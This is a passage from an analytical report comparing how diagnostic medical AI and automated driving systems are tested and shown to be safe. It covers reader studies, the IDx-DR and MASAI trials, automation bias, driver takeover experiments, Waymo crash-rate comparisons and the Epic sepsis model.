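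FDA researchers have also experimented with synthetic images. In 2018, Badano and colleagues compared two kinds of breast scanner using 2,986 computer-generated women and a program that looked for lesions. The results favoured the newer scanner, as did those of an earlier clinical trial. However, the study was a demonstration, and it tested scanners rather than a diagnostic model. FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models applies to models built from physics or physiology, so it doesn't cover how a maker should justify test images from a generator that learned from data.

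### Which roads and which patients

An average result can hide a group for whom the system works badly. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of software that reads heart traces, says that medical researchers increasingly report results by sex, age and ethnicity. It also finds that performance falls by very different amounts at different institutions. FDA's draft guidance recommends reporting results by site and scanner as well as by patient group.

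In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues used five datasets from around the world to test models that read chest X-rays. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, and the problem was worse for people in two of these groups, such as Black women.

Carmakers organise their test coverage mainly by road, weather and type of object. They usually treat pedestrians as one type of object, whatever their age or skin colour. Even the fairness requirement that Abbaspour and colleagues derived for automated driving compared urban roads with rural ones.

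For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues labelled the people in 8,311 street images and tested eight pedestrian detectors on the images. The proportion of pedestrians missed was about 20% higher for children than for adults. They also found differences in detection between men and women at night. Only 3,513 people had skin-tone labels, compared with 20,115 who had age labels, so the study is weaker evidence on whether darker-skinned pedestrians are at greater risk.

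Some of the difference in detection between children and adults may be due to size, since a child fills fewer pixels at the same distance, but that doesn't make it less dangerous. The tests also used single images, while a real car has many chances to detect a child and may have radar. A track test with dummies of different sizes would show how much of the difference remains when the car has to brake.

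The legal tests help explain why the domains divide their results differently. A device maker has to show a benefit to the patients named in the intended use, so it has to describe them. If it has too little data on children, it can limit the device to adults. A carmaker describes roads and weather in its ODD, but it can't choose who crosses the street. It therefore has more reason than a device maker to test for differences between people, yet the usual coverage measures make those differences easier to miss.

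### What the software's users do

A study on stored slides can show that a model finds ten cancers the original pathologists missed, but not whether the pathologists would have believed the model. They might have looked at the marked spots, seen nothing convincing and kept their diagnosis, or barely looked because they were so used to false alarms. The study also can't show whether finding those cancers would have helped the patients.

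Simulated tests of driver assistance have the same weakness. Engineers can program a virtual driver to brake 1.5 seconds after a warning, but the result holds only if real drivers do the same after months in which the car has handled everything itself. For an automated driving system, how people outside the car behave matters more. A simulator can show that the car avoids a listed collision, but pedestrians may step out more readily once they learn that it always stops, which would also affect how many people get hurt.

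## Experiments with people: clinical trials, reader studies and driver studies

Only an experiment with people can show whether a pathologist accepts a model's correct result, or whether a driver notices in time that the car isn't braking. Medical researchers mainly use three designs. In a reader study, clinicians judge stored cases with and without the model. In a prospective accuracy trial, researchers recruit patients, run the software on them in an ordinary clinic and compare its results with a reference standard. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the software and compare the two groups' outcomes. Driving experiments mostly take place in simulators and on test tracks, where researchers measure how people react when they need to intervene.

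### Reader studies

In a typical reader study, every clinician reads every case twice, once with the model's output and once without, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. Researchers can then compare each clinician's two sets of answers, so a dozen readers can be enough even if their skills vary.

In one such experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the help of AI software, their average area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but chance could explain either change. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked at less of the breast when they had the software and spent longer on the areas that contained a lesion. Reading this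 way is efficient if the software has marked the right place, but it could make a radiologist less likely to find a cancer that the software has missed.

Reader studies are artificial. Half the women whose scans are used in a study can have cancer, whereas radiologists find it in roughly five out of 1,000 women in ordinary screening. Radiologists in a study also know that their mistakes won't harm any patient, and nobody is waiting for the next result.

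Even so, an experiment of this kind can expose a wrong assumption about how a model will help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors using AI, describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. A maker that tested only the model would have greatly overestimated how much it helped the doctors.

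### A prospective accuracy trial: IDx-DR

IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. No clinician checks the photographs before the software gives its result, so a reader study was not suitable. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) instead tested the software on patients in ten primary care clinics, whose own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. The researchers froze the software before the trial and discussed the pass marks with FDA. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images and scans of the same eyes, and a specialist centre graded them.

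The researchers could fully analyse results from 819 of the 900 people who enrolled. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 others. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%, against pass marks of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the pass mark. More reassuringly, the software missed only one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

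An almost identical version of the software had found 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop. The laboratory's experts had judged the same photographs that the software analysed, so disease that wasn't visible in them could not count as a miss. The clinic staff were less skilled photographers, and the trial had less opportunity to select convenient patients. A clinic relying on the laboratory result would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in 100, but the trial suggests it misses about 13.

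In April 2018, FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that could work without a clinician interpreting the images. Later studies show how much the trial's results depended on its procedures. In the trial, staff could retake photographs and widen the pupil with eye drops. About 24% of patients needed the drops, and the software could give a result for 96%. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, without drops and without retakes once the software had rejected a set of images. Staff could not get images from 10.5% of patients and the software rejected those of another 26.1%, so only 63% received a result.

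The patients without a result were older on average, and small pupils and cataracts were among the main problems. Among patients with a result, the software rated the disease as more severe than the examining ophthalmologist did in 41%, and less severe in under 5%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimates harmless to the patient, but a clinic would still have to find appointments for everyone referred unnecessarily. The German study was stricter than normal use and included people already treated for retinopathy, so it isn't a fair repeat of the original trial. It does show that a clinic can't expect the same performance without the eye drops.

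An accurate test also has to reach the people who need it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an immediate examination with the software or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% in the second. The software flagged 25 people, of whom 16 went on to see a specialist. Judging by a retina expert's review of the images, 15 of the 25 were false alarms. The founder of the software's maker co-wrote the paper. The trial measured how many people had their eyes examined and did not measure whether this preserved their sight.

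Companies disagree about how widely clinics use these systems. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for a competitor, claim in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that IDx-DR and another early system account for less than 0.1% of American screenings. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* gives the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. Both figures could be true. About 40 million Americans need an annual examination and fewer than half get one, so 0.1% would be under 20,000 screenings a year, or fewer than 20 per clinic.

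### A randomised trial: MASAI

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could replace some of those readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

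*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported results on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) then reported how many women had interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next screening.

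| Result | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

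Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and did not significantly increase false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in this rate, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore showed that screening with AI was not much worse by this measure, but not that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" without mentioning that chance could explain the difference.

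If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers, but there were only 11 fewer. Although chance affects both numbers, many of the extra cancers would probably have been found after those two years, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but treating a harmless one exposes a woman to surgery or drugs without any benefit. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

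MASAI is nevertheless much stronger evidence for a safety case than the model's accuracy on stored images. It tested the whole procedure, including any mistakes the software led radiologists to make, with nearly half of the human readings removed. A hospital that kept the software but changed the rule for choosing between one and two readers would be using a procedure the trial did not test.

### How many devices have this evidence

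Few devices have evidence like MASAI's. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials, 30 of which were prospective. Most of the trials measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

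These figures are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links in FDA's device summaries, so they would have missed any trial that a summary did not mention. Their list includes no trial known to have taken place in a single country outside the United States, so it appears to omit MASAI, even though the software in that trial has FDA clearance.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used another research group's count of the studies described in FDA's public documents. The dataset covers 903 devices authorised by August 2024. It lists a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%), no study for 218 (24%) and no information either way for 180 (20%). According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, only 8% of the studies were prospective and 2% were randomised.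 If those percentages refer to the 505 devices with a study, fewer than one in 20 of all the devices had a prospective study and about one in 100 had a randomised one.

Orthopaedic devices show a similar pattern. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of applications reported a formal clinical trial, 68.6% a retrospective analysis and 22.8% no clinical testing. Companies may have shown FDA evidence that isn't public, but hospitals can't use it when deciding whether to buy the product.

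Regulators have reasons to accept less than a randomised trial. American law requires FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer its questions, and the 510(k) route lets most devices rely partly on a predicate. For software that only reads an image, a study of stored images can provide much of the evidence needed without delaying a useful product. Trials are also slow compared with software development. The MASAI trial began recruiting in April 2021 and its main result appeared in January 2026, when a maker would normally have released newer versions.

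The European Union may soon let more makers of medical devices rely entirely on non-clinical data, such as computer simulations, under a proposal described in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The paper suggests this could suit AI devices for which randomised studies are impractical, but raises concerns about whether the remaining evidence would protect patients from higher-risk products.

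The argument for lighter evidence is reasonable for a program that measures the angle of a bone on an X-ray, because the surgeon can see a bad measurement at once. The argument is weaker for software that looks for cancer. The risk class of such software often depends on a clinician making the final decision, yet few makers have to show in a trial how often the clinician catches the software's mistakes.

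### Drivers who have to take over

Researchers have studied the same problem in cars for years. In a typical experiment, a volunteer reads or plays a game in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. The car then sounds a warning, perhaps because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane. The researchers record how long the volunteer takes to look up, hold the wheel and start braking or steering, and whether the manoeuvre is safe.

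A 2019 analysis of 129 such studies, led by Bo Zhang, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and reacted faster in urgent situations and after practice. The average is of limited use for assessing safety because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In a 2017 experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over at 70 mph when nothing dangerous was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and a car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds.

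Drivers who take over quickly can still do it badly. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and let the driver look away, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins its own emergency procedure. That seems sensible for most people, but the slowest driver in the 2017 experiment would have missed the deadline.

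Driver assistance presents a different difficulty. The system may give no warning because it can't detect its own failure, and the driver is supposed to notice. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested this on a track with 76 people. The car steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to respond to a stationary dummy car or a large bag in its path. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They seem to have trusted the car to respond until it was too late.

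This result is troubling for the rules on monitoring drivers. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that continuously help the driver to steer and to control the car's speed. It does not cover an emergency brake like SMIRK. The car must monitor whether the driver is still engaged, using signs such as where they are looking and whether they are holding the wheel. If the driver looks away, the car must warn them within five seconds, then give stronger warnings, and finally slow to a stop if they do not respond. The maker must also design the system to discourage drivers from relying on it too much.

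At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in those five seconds, so the rule still allows a dangerous lapse, though it should stop some drivers from reading their phones for long periods. But most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's track could have passed this kind of check, because their eyes and hands were in the right place. A camera can detect whether a driver is looking at a stopped car more easily than whether they intend to brake.

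Drivers also learn how the warnings work. In 2024, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who had each driven a car with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned to respond just enough to keep the warnings from escalating, and some used the time between warnings for other activities. Fourteen drivers are too few to show how common this is, but the finding is still a good reason for manufacturers to test their warnings over weeks rather than in half-hour sessions with first-time users.

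### Wrong advice and lost skills among clinicians

Clinicians can also accept a wrong output, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

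The experiment may overstate the danger to patients. The radiologists chose between several categories of suspicion, and not every wrong category would have led to a missed cancer. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong, although this should have made the radiologists trust the suggestions less.

Training does not necessarily solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received only correct advice scored about 85%, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%. Sánchez treats this kind of evidence as preliminary. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have alone.

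These doctors had far more time than a driver does. Radiologists can look at a mammogram again or ask a colleague, but they will do so only if something seems wrong. A plausible error made with high confidence gives them no reason to do either. The extra minutes or hours therefore protect patients less than they appear to in a hazard analysis.

Long-term use of AI may also weaken the skills that people need to catch errors. In colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four centres started using it routinely. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some or all of the fall.

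Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software assistance raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor whose unassisted performance has slightly declined may therefore still find more adenomas while using the software. The loss of skill matters when the software is unavailable, or when it misses something that the doctor would once have noticed.

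Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, compare this with aviation, where pilots who relied heavily on automation became slower to notice problems and less prepared to fly manually. They suggest that clinicians should do a minimum amount of work without AI and practise cases in which it fails. Hospitals could also occasionally switch the AI off without notice to see how well staff cope. These proposals have not been tested as treatments for lost skills, but a hospital could try them in a randomised trial fairly cheaply. It would be harder to make private motorists practise driving without assistance, since most never take another test after they get their licence.

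### What a human check is worth

A human check can be useful without reducing risk by as much as the safety case claims. In the invented biopsy example, the pathologist accepted one wrong all-clear in ten, which led to serious harm for five men in 100,000. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right 37 percentage points less often when the suggestion was wrong. If pathologists accepted wrong all-clears at a similar rate, the harm would rise to between 18 and 19 men in 100,000, which is one level higher on the example's probability scale. Mammograms differ from biopsies, so a maker shouldn't simply copy this figure, but it should be able to justify using a much lower one.

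Engineers make a similar assumption when they rate controllability. Under ISO 26262, a hazard is "simply" controllable if at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, and "normally" controllable if at least 90% can. On Volvo's track, 72% of drivers avoided a crash, which would give the hazard the worst rating. A driver used to SMIRK braking may therefore not compensate for a missed pedestrian as easily as Borg and colleagues assumed.

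The best controllability rating also requires a large experiment to support it. By the rule of three, about 300 drivers would have to face the failure without a single crash to show a success rate of 99%. Carmakers often test about 20 drivers. If all 20 succeed, that supports a rate of about 86%, which is not enough on its own even for the middle rating, so carmakers have to rely partly on expert judgement.

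The direct way to test how well people catch a system's errors is to insert errors on purpose. A maker of biopsy software could add wrong results to a reader study, in realistic proportions, and count how many the pathologists catch. A carmaker can stage failures on a track after drivers have had weeks to become comfortable with the system. Volunteers in both experiments will tend to be at their most attentive, because they know someone is studying them. If they still miss many of the errors, the maker should not claim that human checking makes the system much safer.

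None of this means that people should be removed from the process. In MASAI, radiologists using software that must sometimes have been wrong found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it. That is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't show what fraction of the software's errors the radiologists caught, which a maker usually needs to know for a hazard analysis.

### Randomised trials and the approval of vehicles

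Vehicle approval in the UN, EU and American systems does not rest on randomised trials of whether automated cars reduce deaths. The main practical reason is that deaths are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to show a 20% reduction, assuming that the death rate for human drivers was already known. A randomised trial would also have to measure that rate in its human-driven group, which roughly doubles the distance each group must cover.

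Road trials also raise a problem of consent, because a patient can refuse to join a trial but a pedestrian can't choose which cars pass her. This is a strong objection to putting a car of unknown safety on the road to learn how dangerous it is, but a weaker one to randomisation itself. If an authority has already allowed both automated and human-driven taxis in a city, assigning them to calls at random does not obviously expose pedestrians to more risk than letting the company decide.

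It is also unclear who should be in the comparison group. MASAI compared the software with the screening that women would otherwise have received. Automated cars replace drivers of all kinds, but the UN standard calls for comparison with a competent and careful driver. A company could hire trained, sober drivers for the comparison, but they would be safer than the drivers its cars will mostly replace.

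Researchers have run large randomised trials in road safety. Around 1980, a study in DeKalb County, Georgia, assigned about 16,000 high-school students to different kinds of driver education or to none. A later analysis found that those offered the most thorough course were more likely to get a licence and more likely to crash. A comparison of crashes per mile could have missed the increase in crashes, because the course appears to have affected how much the students drove. Automated cars might similarly be safer per mile but lead people to travel more.

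A robotaxi company could run a comparable trial by randomly assigning customers in the same area to automated or human-driven cars. If it counted all reported crashes instead of deaths, it would need about 130 million miles in each group to detect a 20% reduction. Waymo had driven more than that without human drivers by early 2026. The human-driven group would be expensive, though, because at 25 mph it would take over five million hours of paid driving.

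Driver assistance would be much easier to randomise. With the owners' permission, a carmaker could send a new warning strategy to half of its cars in a software update and compare how often drivers in each half look away or brake hard. These events are common enough that a trial with a few thousand cars would give a clear result within months.

Such trials would still leave approval authorities without much of the information they need. Drivers who brake hard less often may be no less likely to kill someone. The two groups also share the same roads, so an automated car's cautious driving could change how nearby human drivers behave and make the groups harder to compare. Most importantly, a trial on public roads can start only after someone has decided that the car is safe enough to take part.

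That reply is convincing for an automated driving system before its first release, but much less so for driver assistance. The main uncertainty there is often whether the driver will intervene, and researchers can test that on a closed track. The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people to test software that does one narrow task. An experiment with 300 drivers and a staged failure would be smaller and would put no pedestrian at risk.

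## Measurement in use: crash rates and patient outcomes

Once a product is in use, researchers can measure harm per mile driven or per patient seen, and they no longer have to argue that a test resembles reality. They still have to find out when harm occurs, which is the main difficulty for diagnostic software. They also need a fair rate to compare with, either for human drivers or for care without the software, and finding one is the main difficulty for robotaxis.

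### Waymo's crash rate

The largest set of figures comes from Waymo, whose *Safety Impact* reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

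| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

The counts in the first three rows are derived from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but not for error in the human rate, so they are too narrow if that rate is wrong.

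The biggest difference is at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Frequent braking for obstacles that aren't there would raise Waymo's figure, but it is still about half the human one.

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently covering 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This method needs no mileage data, so the paper covers every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. It can't show whether any company's cars crash less often, but its results agree with Waymo's about which types of crash have become less common.

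### The human benchmark

The crash rate for human drivers is harder to establish than Waymo's. Waymo starts with police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles, and only on surface streets because it has driven few miles on freeways. It then has to make three choices that can change the result considerably.

The first is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the right kind of figure to compare with. Compared with 1.9, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear about 70% worse.

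Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each. Their average is four, but a robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5.2. Waymo does this calculation for small areas of each city. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

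Finally, NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which gives a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without this correction the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

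*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparisons of crash rates per mile are valid only if the geography, type of road and definition of a crash also match.

### An outside check and an insurance study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed. To account for under-reporting, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger removed minor crashes from the companies' figures instead of adding unreported crashes to the human figures. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%).

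Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%). The researchers' judgements of which crashes were reportable were subjective but seem reasonable, since the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and 16% of the others.

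Some of the results for individual cities and crash types are less impressive. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, based on only two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19% higher, but that figure is based on three crashes and its interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high, so it is almost no evidence either way.

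In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the human rate there at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counts only crashes known to the police. Waymo's adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS one. Since Waymo's cars drive mainly in the denser part of the region, its benchmark is probably the closer match. Waymo's rate is lower than either benchmark, but the size of the reduction should be treated as much less certain than the intervals suggest.

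Insurance claims provide a third kind of evidence. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, claims for property damage were 88% lower and claims for injury 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

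Liability claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, and they show that someone held the driver or the company responsible, which crash counts leave out. However, the estimate for injury claims is based on only two claims against Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 26. That is a reduction of about 92%, with a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 99%.

### Objections and replies

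Much of this evidence depends on data that Waymo reports about itself. The law requires Waymo to report crashes to NHTSA, and outsiders can download the data and repeat Waymo's analysis. But Waymo is the only source of the mileage figures, which it reports voluntarily and which the IIHS study also uses. Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for its injury rate to match the human benchmark, which is hard to believe because its insurers and regulators watch it closely.

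More seriously, no other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, but could not calculate a crash rate. A company with poor results has a reason to keep its mileage private. IIHS's president says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The researchers want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and place.

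Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The benchmark comes from the same cities, so this does not make the comparison unfair, but it limits what anyone can infer about other places. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow, so a regulator in Stockholm would learn little from it about winter driving.

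Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths alone, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries. This is sensible, because leaving deaths out would make a car look safer if its few bad crashes were all fatal. However, deaths and serious injuries don't necessarily fall at the same rate.

The software also changed many times over those 271 million miles. Waymo replies that its recent miles outnumber the early ones, and that researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study features such as emergency braking. The first point is correct, since Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and so drove more than a third of the total in the first half of 2026. But a pooled rate is nearly useless for judging a single release. Suppose one version had injury crashes at twice the usual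 rate and drove five million miles before Waymo replaced it. It would have had about seven such crashes instead of three or four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, so there are fewer people inside to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had no one in them, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones. This must account for part of the reduction in injuries, but it probably isn't the main reason, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag figures show a similar reduction.

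The most important objection for approval is that the benchmark is the average driver rather than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo has modelled an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulated collisions, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The comparison with recent car models is a small step towards a careful-driver benchmark. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not make a system "safe". Waymo doesn't claim that its comparison settles whether its system is safe either. It relies on its safety case before release and uses crash rates afterwards to check that case.

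### The Epic sepsis model

The clinical equivalent of a crash rate is the share of patients a model gets wrong in ordinary use. The best-known example of such a measurement is for a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Epic, which sells electronic record systems, supplied the model with its software, and hundreds of American hospitals used it before there was much independent evidence about it.

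In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model based on 38,455 stays at their hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

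One likely reason for the gap is when predictions were counted. The model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In a 2024 study of about 77,000 stays, led by Fahad Kamran at the same university, the area under the curve was 0.87 when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and to about chance when they used only those from before the first signs that doctors had recognised the problem. A model can therefore look accurate in hospital records while giving doctors very little new information.

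By then Epic had released a second version, in 2022, which used a different definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic advised each hospital to train it on its own patients before using it. Local training should improve the fit, but it makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about another, because the two hospitals are not using quite the same model.

The first version may still have helped some patients. A randomised trial published in 2022 tested it with 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Showing the alert to doctors and a pharmacist cut the typical time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients in that group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, where a pharmacist was ready to act on the alert.

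### Breast screening in routine use

PRAIM, published by Nora Eisemann and colleagues in 2025, is one of the largest observational studies of diagnostic AI in routine use. It covers the German breast screening programme. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists screened 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with AI support. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature alerted the radiologist.

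Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. After adjustment, the increase was 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back for more tests did not rise. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, which is direct evidence that radiologists correctly changed their minds.

The radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram, and they used it more often when the mammogram looked normal. Without an adjustment, the software group would have had easier cases. Eisemann and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on the readers involved and the software's own assessment of each mammogram. This method is reasonable, but it can't correct for anything the radiologists noticed that the data did not record. The randomised MASAI trial avoided this problem and also found more cancers with AI, which makes the German result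 easier to believe.

PRAIM's published results cover cancers found at screening but not interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so they don't show how many cancers the software and the radiologists both missed. This gap is common in studies of clinical AI. It has no close equivalent in Waymo's figures, because a serious crash doesn't go unnoticed for two years as a missed cancer can.

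### How hospitals look for drift

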